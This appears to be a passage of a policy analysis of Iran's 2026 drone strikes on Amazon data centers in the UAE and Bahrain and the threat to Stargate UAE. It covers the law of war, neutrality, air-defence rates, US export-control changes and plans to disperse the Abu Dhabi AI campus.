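A home state could still trade away a foreign AI site, perhaps by agreeing with a rival to close it or to ban frontier training there. An ageing cluster would be especially tempting to offer, as the Jupiters were, because its owner would lose little by giving it up. The host could lose tax revenue, jobs and influence without learning why.

Ownership was divided in Turkey much as it probably is in Abu Dhabi, where an Emirati company seems to own the chips and an American company controls the models. Turkey's missiles were useless without American warheads, but the UAE could run open models on its machines after the Americans left, so it could demand more for its consent than Turkey did. It could also insist that the hosting contract provide compensation if a deal with another state led the tenant to leave. That would not stop such a deal, but the UAE would know in advance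 what it would be owed.

A deal to limit training at the site would also depend on the host. Two great powers could agree on inspections, but the inspectors would need the host's permission to enter, and a small state can refuse both powers, as Castro did in 1962. The Americans could verify the withdrawal without his permission because they could watch the missiles leave by sea. A rival could also watch server racks leave an AI site, but it could not tell whether a copy of the model had already been sent elsewhere.

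## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. By contrast, neither superpower attacked the other's missiles in Turkey or Cuba in 1962. A month after the strikes, Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. It has not done so, but Emirati officials are redesigning the wider campus. The United States has given the UAE much easier access to AI chips as a reward for its help in the war.

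### The attack of March 1

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, in a campaign Washington named Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Shahed drones, which explode on impact, hit two UAE sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

Amazon did not name the cause at first, reporting only "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire," according to an early notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* (2026). Firefighters had cut the building's power, including its generators. Late on March 2, Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two UAE sites and that another had hit close to a site in Bahrain, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Amazon's list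 of the damage, quoted in Fortune (2026), included water damage from putting out the fires. Amazon's notice put one of the hits at 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Many accounts put the attack before dawn, possibly because some writers mistook Pacific time for local time.

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers separate enough that a failure in one should not stop the others. The attack shut down two of the UAE region's three zones for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). People across the Gulf could not use banking apps, pay for taxis or order food. Amazon waived its fees in the region for all of March and advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East.

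Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. On September 15, more than six months after the attack, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones. In Bahrain, the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what the system's backups could withstand. Amazon promised its Bahrain customers another update in early 2027.

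Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had already restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Some public bodies may not have had that choice. Gulf states require agencies to keep sensitive data inside the country, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* argues that these laws kept the data in the buildings under attack. The article doesn't name an agency that lost records this way. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine instead moved government data to clouds both at home and abroad, which is safer for a country under bombardment than requiring the only copy to stay at home.

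### What Iran claimed and what others confirmed

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed several more attacks after March 1, but Amazon has confirmed direct hits only on the two UAE sites.

| Date and place | Amazon or the host government | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, UAE | Amazon: drones directly struck two sites | The Guards claimed responsibility |
| March 1, Bahrain | Amazon: a drone strike nearby damaged one site | Fars news agency: a deliberate attack on the site |
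| Late March, Bahrain | Amazon: drone activity disrupted service | No claim reported |
| April 1–2, Bahrain | Government: a fire at an unnamed company's site after an Iranian attack | The Guards: struck Amazon's data center |
| April 2, Dubai | Government: denied any strike on Oracle | The Guards: struck Oracle's data center |
| July, Bahrain | No confirmation on Amazon's status page | The Guards: "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure |

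The Fars claim about March 1 is hard to reconcile with Amazon's account that a drone hit nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike. Iran may have presented an accident as a success. The cause of the late March disruption is also uncertain. In *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026), The Nation (Thailand) could not establish whether a drone had hit the site.

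The April claim about Amazon has better support. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Regional outlets identified the burning building as a site in Hamala owned by the telecoms company Batelco, where Amazon also keeps equipment, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*. Markovic reports that the loss of a second Bahrain zone in April took the whole region offline. The Guards made the Oracle claim in the same statement, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), but nobody outside Iran has confirmed it.

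The July claim comes from W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The Bahrain region had been offline since April, so a missile would have hit machines that no longer served customers. It could still have destroyed disks that Amazon hoped to recover, but Amazon did not break down the damage by date in its September announcement.

Iran also published lists of future targets. On March 11, a news outlet close to the Guards named 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts six belonging to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Some were offices rather than data centers. On the same day, a strike hit a Tehran data center that was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary records for the Guards and the Iranian army, disrupting their pay. At the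 end of March, the Guards threatened 18 companies by name. G42 was one of two non-American companies on the list.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

On April 3, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

The video included a map of the campus's supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war. A missile that missed the base could hit the campus, much as a nearby drone strike damaged Amazon's site in Bahrain. Iran could also use the base as an excuse to call the area military. But air defences around the base may protect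 the campus too.

Iran had not attacked Stargate UAE by April 8, when Pakistan brokered a truce. Fighting had resumed by June 11, when the Guards said they had struck bases in Kuwait and Bahrain (Hilotin and Borbon, *US renews Iran attacks, Tehran says it closed Strait of Hormuz*). Iran and the US agreed to another halt on June 28 (The Straits Times, *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks*, 2026), but by July 10 Trump had declared the ceasefire over (Abraham, *Ceasefire over, talks on*).

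Zolfaghari's threat came closest to being tested later that month, when the Guards said the United States had struck Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in south-western Iran. They announced retaliation against Amazon in Bahrain, not Stargate UAE. The unfinished plant may not have met the threat's condition, or the Guards may have preferred an easier target. In September, Reuters reported that work on Stargate's first phase was continuing and mentioned no strike on the site. By late October, the United States was withdrawing some troops from the region while indirect talks continued, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

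Iran's threat against the half-built computing campus may not explain why Trump had still not bombed Iran's power plants in late May. Iran could also threaten the Gulf's own power plants and oil, which mattered far more to its neighbours and to the world economy. Destroying the campus would have ended its use as leverage. It held few chips or none in April, and Iran could expect that leverage to grow each month.

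### Why Iran attacked data centers

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) thinks Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, because it had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data center is a large target for a Shahed drone. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the strikes the first documented case of a deliberate military attack on commercial data centers of this kind.

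One likely motive was to punish the hosts for their ties with Washington. The Gulf states had spent years attracting American technology companies, and the attack damaged their reputation as safe places to invest. Technology companies also account for much of the growth in the American stock market, so a threat to them could hurt Trump at home. The choice of targets fits this motive, since Iran is not known to have struck any of the Gulf data centers that belong to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. But Iran may also have chosen American targets simply because the United States was bombing it.

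Iran's Fars news agency said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military uses Amazon's cloud and runs the AI model Claude on it for some intelligence tasks. Several news organizations reported that the military had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran.

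According to UNIDIR, no public information shows whether the Amazon data centers that Iran hit were contributing to military operations, and RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew. Responsible Statecraft and CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* both state that the same Amazon infrastructure served Gulf banks and processed targeting data for American forces. That is true of Amazon's cloud as a whole, but Amazon has data centers on several continents, and neither article presents evidence that the targeting work ran in the buildings that Iran hit.

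The attack disrupted daily life, and Iran may have wanted that for its own sake. Even people nowhere near a drone strike lost access to their bank accounts. But the outages don't prove that Iran planned this effect. The Guards could hardly have known which banks depended on which building, since RUSI finds that most governments don't know which buildings their own services depend on.

### When the law allows an attack on a data center

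The law of war protects civilian objects from attack but not military ones. Under the usual test, quoted by UNIDIR, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage. The wording comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers think this rule binds every state.

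An army's own data center is a lawful target, while one that serves only banks and taxi firms is not. A commercial cloud site may serve both soldiers and civilians. If its military work makes it a lawful target, an enemy may attack it even if most of its customers are civilians. But the enemy must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. RUSI would count failed services and lost data as part of that harm, along with deaths and injuries.

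Cloud computing makes both judgements difficult. An army can move its work to another region when one building fails, so an attacker may gain very little by hitting it. UNIDIR says lawyers must assess the military advantage without considering such backups. On that view, a site that runs important military work can be a lawful target even if losing it would barely affect the army. The attacker also can't easily find out whose work a building holds, because cloud companies don't publish this and can move the work at any time.

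On the public evidence, the March 1 attack was probably unlawful. Under the 1977 protocol, an attacker in doubt about a normally civilian object must presume that it is civilian. Fars weakened Iran's case by saying that the Guards wanted to identify the role of the sites, which an attacker has to establish before striking. Iran may have had unreleased intelligence, so the question is not completely settled.

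The threat to Stargate UAE had an even weaker legal basis. Zolfaghari based it on what the United States might do to power plants in Iran, not on any military work at the site, and the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Trump's threat raised a similar problem, because power and desalination plants mostly serve civilians.

### What neutrality requires of a host

Amazon's sites were in countries that were not openly fighting Iran when the war began. A Hague Convention of 1907 sets out the traditional duties of such countries. Armies at war must stay off neutral territory, and the neutral state must not let either side move troops or munitions across its land or set up a military communications station there. But it does not have to stop them from using telegraph and telephone lines owned by the state or private companies, as long as it treats both sides alike.

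No treaty applies these rules to cloud computing, but the comparison is fairly close. A host could probably let the US military rent ordinary cloud services like any other customer. It would have more trouble justifying a dedicated American military cloud on its soil. Even ordinary services are a problem, because the convention also expects the private owners of the lines to treat both sides alike, and an American cloud company that obeys US sanctions cannot sell the Iranian army the same service.

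A host's data centers would not automatically become lawful targets if it broke these rules. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against enemy forces on neutral territory if the neutral government cannot or will not stop them. The target must still be a military objective, and the United Nations Charter also restricts the use of force against another state. UNIDIR points to a duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians from attack, and asks whether this might require hosts to separate military and civilian data centers.

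The Gulf states could not easily claim neutrality. They hosted American bases, although Responsible Statecraft reported that Washington had not consulted them before attacking Iran. In July the US government wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the operation. The notice does not describe that role or when it started. Iran fired at the Gulf states almost from the first day, and a country under attack may defend itself and accept help.

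A military cloud can run in many countries at once, so an enemy trying to shut it down might have to bomb countries far from the fighting. UNIDIR warns that such attacks could widen a war.

### How many missiles and drones got through

Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, according to Soliman (2026) in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. Defenses stopped about 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones, while 150 missiles and 253 drones got through. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible".

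Those rates are impressive for a whole region, but they would not protect an individual site that Iran was determined to hit. If each drone independently had a 4.9 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one reaching a given data center would be about 50 percent with 14 drones and about 92 percent with 50. Fifty drones are less than 1 percent of the number that Iran launched in those ten weeks.

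A single hit can be enough to stop a data center. Cooling units and generators often stand outside the main building, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers could take a site offline. Destroying a campus that covers several square miles would take far more, and an owner who kept spare cooling equipment might restart within days.

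The average could mislead in either direction. It mixes heavily defended bases with lightly defended places, and the defenders may have let some drones fall where they would do no harm. It also depends on the supply of interceptors, which RUSI thinks Iran wanted to deplete. Soliman says the Gulf states could better protect data centers by putting air defences around each group of them or by strengthening the national systems that already protect cities and bases. He expects the second option to cost more, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few sites.

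### How the United States responded

None of these analyses mentions an American strike in retaliation for the damage to Amazon's sites. The United States was already bombing Iran, so a separate reprisal would have been hard to recognise. The strike on the Bank Sepah data center was not clearly a reprisal, because CSIS does not say who carried it out and stopping soldiers' pay was reason enough for an attack in wartime.

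Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS article, called for a clear policy that an attack on the assets of critical American companies is an attack on the United States. Her proposal implies that no such policy existed when Iran attacked. She wanted Washington to answer the first test of the policy with "decisive force". She also proposed that the government share intelligence with the companies sooner and consider acting as a backup insurer if private insurance did not cover acts of war.

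Iran risked little by adding Amazon to its targets, because on March 1 it was already suffering most of the punishment the United States was willing to inflict.

After the attack, American policy mostly aimed to strengthen the host country. On July 10, the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE's status under US export rules, citing the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The UAE again promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States.

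The new rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. It gives the same right to Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI for their operations in the UAE. These permissions have no expiry date, unlike the temporary ones for G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Other companies still need a licence or a place on the approved list (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The government must decide within 30 days whether to add an applicant to the list. Separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply to approved buyers, so they can't lawfully pass the chips to a banned Chinese customer.

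Emirati officials had wanted easier access to chips for years. After the war began, they took their case directly to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. They cited India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major American defence partner. Experts told the Journal that the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner in the war did not prove the UAE could keep a data center secure.

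Sobolik is right that the two are different, since shooting down drones doesn't show that a country can catch a spy copying model weights. Washington also gave up its best source of leverage over the UAE when it granted a standing exemption, because it can no longer review each shipment in advance. It can still remove a buyer from the list, but it would have to act publicly and against a wartime partner.

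On July 28, the American military command for the Middle East announced a joint AI task force with the UAE (CENTCOM, 2026). Task Force Talon Synapse, a team of about 20 Americans and Emiratis in Abu Dhabi, would work on intelligence, protecting critical infrastructure and monitoring threats in the region. The command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, had discussed the idea in 2025 with Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, so it was not simply a response to the attacks.

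Twenty specialists might help the UAE detect incoming drones sooner, but they are far too few to defend a data center. Their presence could support Iran's argument that AI computing in Abu Dhabi serves the American military, particularly because Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42. If the team runs its software on the same machines as civilian customers, an enemy would have a better legal case for attacking those machines than Iran had in March.

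### Spreading out the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the five-gigawatt campus soon after Iran's first attacks. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would probably go ahead on its present site with added protection from aerial attack. They said the UAE would probably spread the rest across the country, with some buildings underground.

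Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. They also plan interceptors for drones and missiles, drone-jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details for security. OpenAI said it was making good progress.

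Spreading the data centers out would make it much harder for one attack to disable them all. This would suit inference, since each site can answer requests on its own. Training one large model across several sites is harder because the chips must exchange results constantly. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through fibre, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to the mountains of Fujairah, but well under a hundredth of that time to travel within a building. Developers can reduce the delay's effect by having distant groups of chips exchange results less often, but they would probably prefer to train their biggest models at one large site, which would remain the best target.

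Burying the machines would slow construction, and the UAE's ability to build quickly was one of its main attractions for American companies. The UAE's main mountains are in the north and east, and some are closer to Iran than the present campus is. A thick layer of rock would protect the servers from drones, but not the power lines, cooling equipment and cables that have to reach the surface.

### Did the attack fail?

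Joseph Farsakh of CSIS writes that, after Iran's attack, Gulf officials are asking whether their alignment with the United States made them safer or made them a target. Responsible Statecraft is more definite, arguing that Washington drew the Gulf into its military system by building the region's computing on American clouds. It calls the requirement to remove Chinese equipment a loyalty test, and notes that G42 met it and then appeared on Iran's list.

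The argument is convincing about Iran's choice of buildings but much less so about its choice of countries. Iran named its corporate targets largely by nationality, and would have been less likely to target Amazon's data centers if a Chinese company had owned them. But it also hit ports, airports, a Dubai resort and gas plants in Qatar, whose government had kept more distance from Washington than the UAE had. Iran would almost certainly have attacked the Gulf states for hosting American bases even if they had hosted no American data centers. Farsakh thinks the UAE suffered more than its neighbours because it had aligned itself most closely with Israel, a choice that had little to do with computing.

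Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the attack failed because the Gulf still has money, cheap energy and a location near large markets. The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar would go ahead. Brookfield's decision is better evidence than al-Otaiba's statement, because ambassadors rarely admit in public that an attack has frightened their government.

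Soliman wrote before the fighting resumed in June and before Amazon gave up on its Bahrain data. Later events still mostly support him on the UAE, where Stargate's construction continued and OpenAI signed more agreements in November. Bahrain is less encouraging. Amazon says it remains committed to customers there, but in September it announced work to replace damaged equipment only in the UAE.

Other investors have become more cautious. Pure Data Centres, a British developer, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion and other projects in the region. Responsible Statecraft reports that insurance has become much more expensive and that investors want higher returns. If war risk raised Stargate UAE's annual insurance and finance costs by even 0.8 percent of its capital cost, the increase would cancel roughly all the savings from cheap electricity.

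The Emirati state can absorb such costs more easily than a private developer can, and it already carries much of Stargate's financial risk through G42. Soliman notes that many Gulf deals reduce American companies' risk in this way. This helps explain why OpenAI has stayed, and it leaves Abu Dhabi to pay most of the cost of protecting the site.
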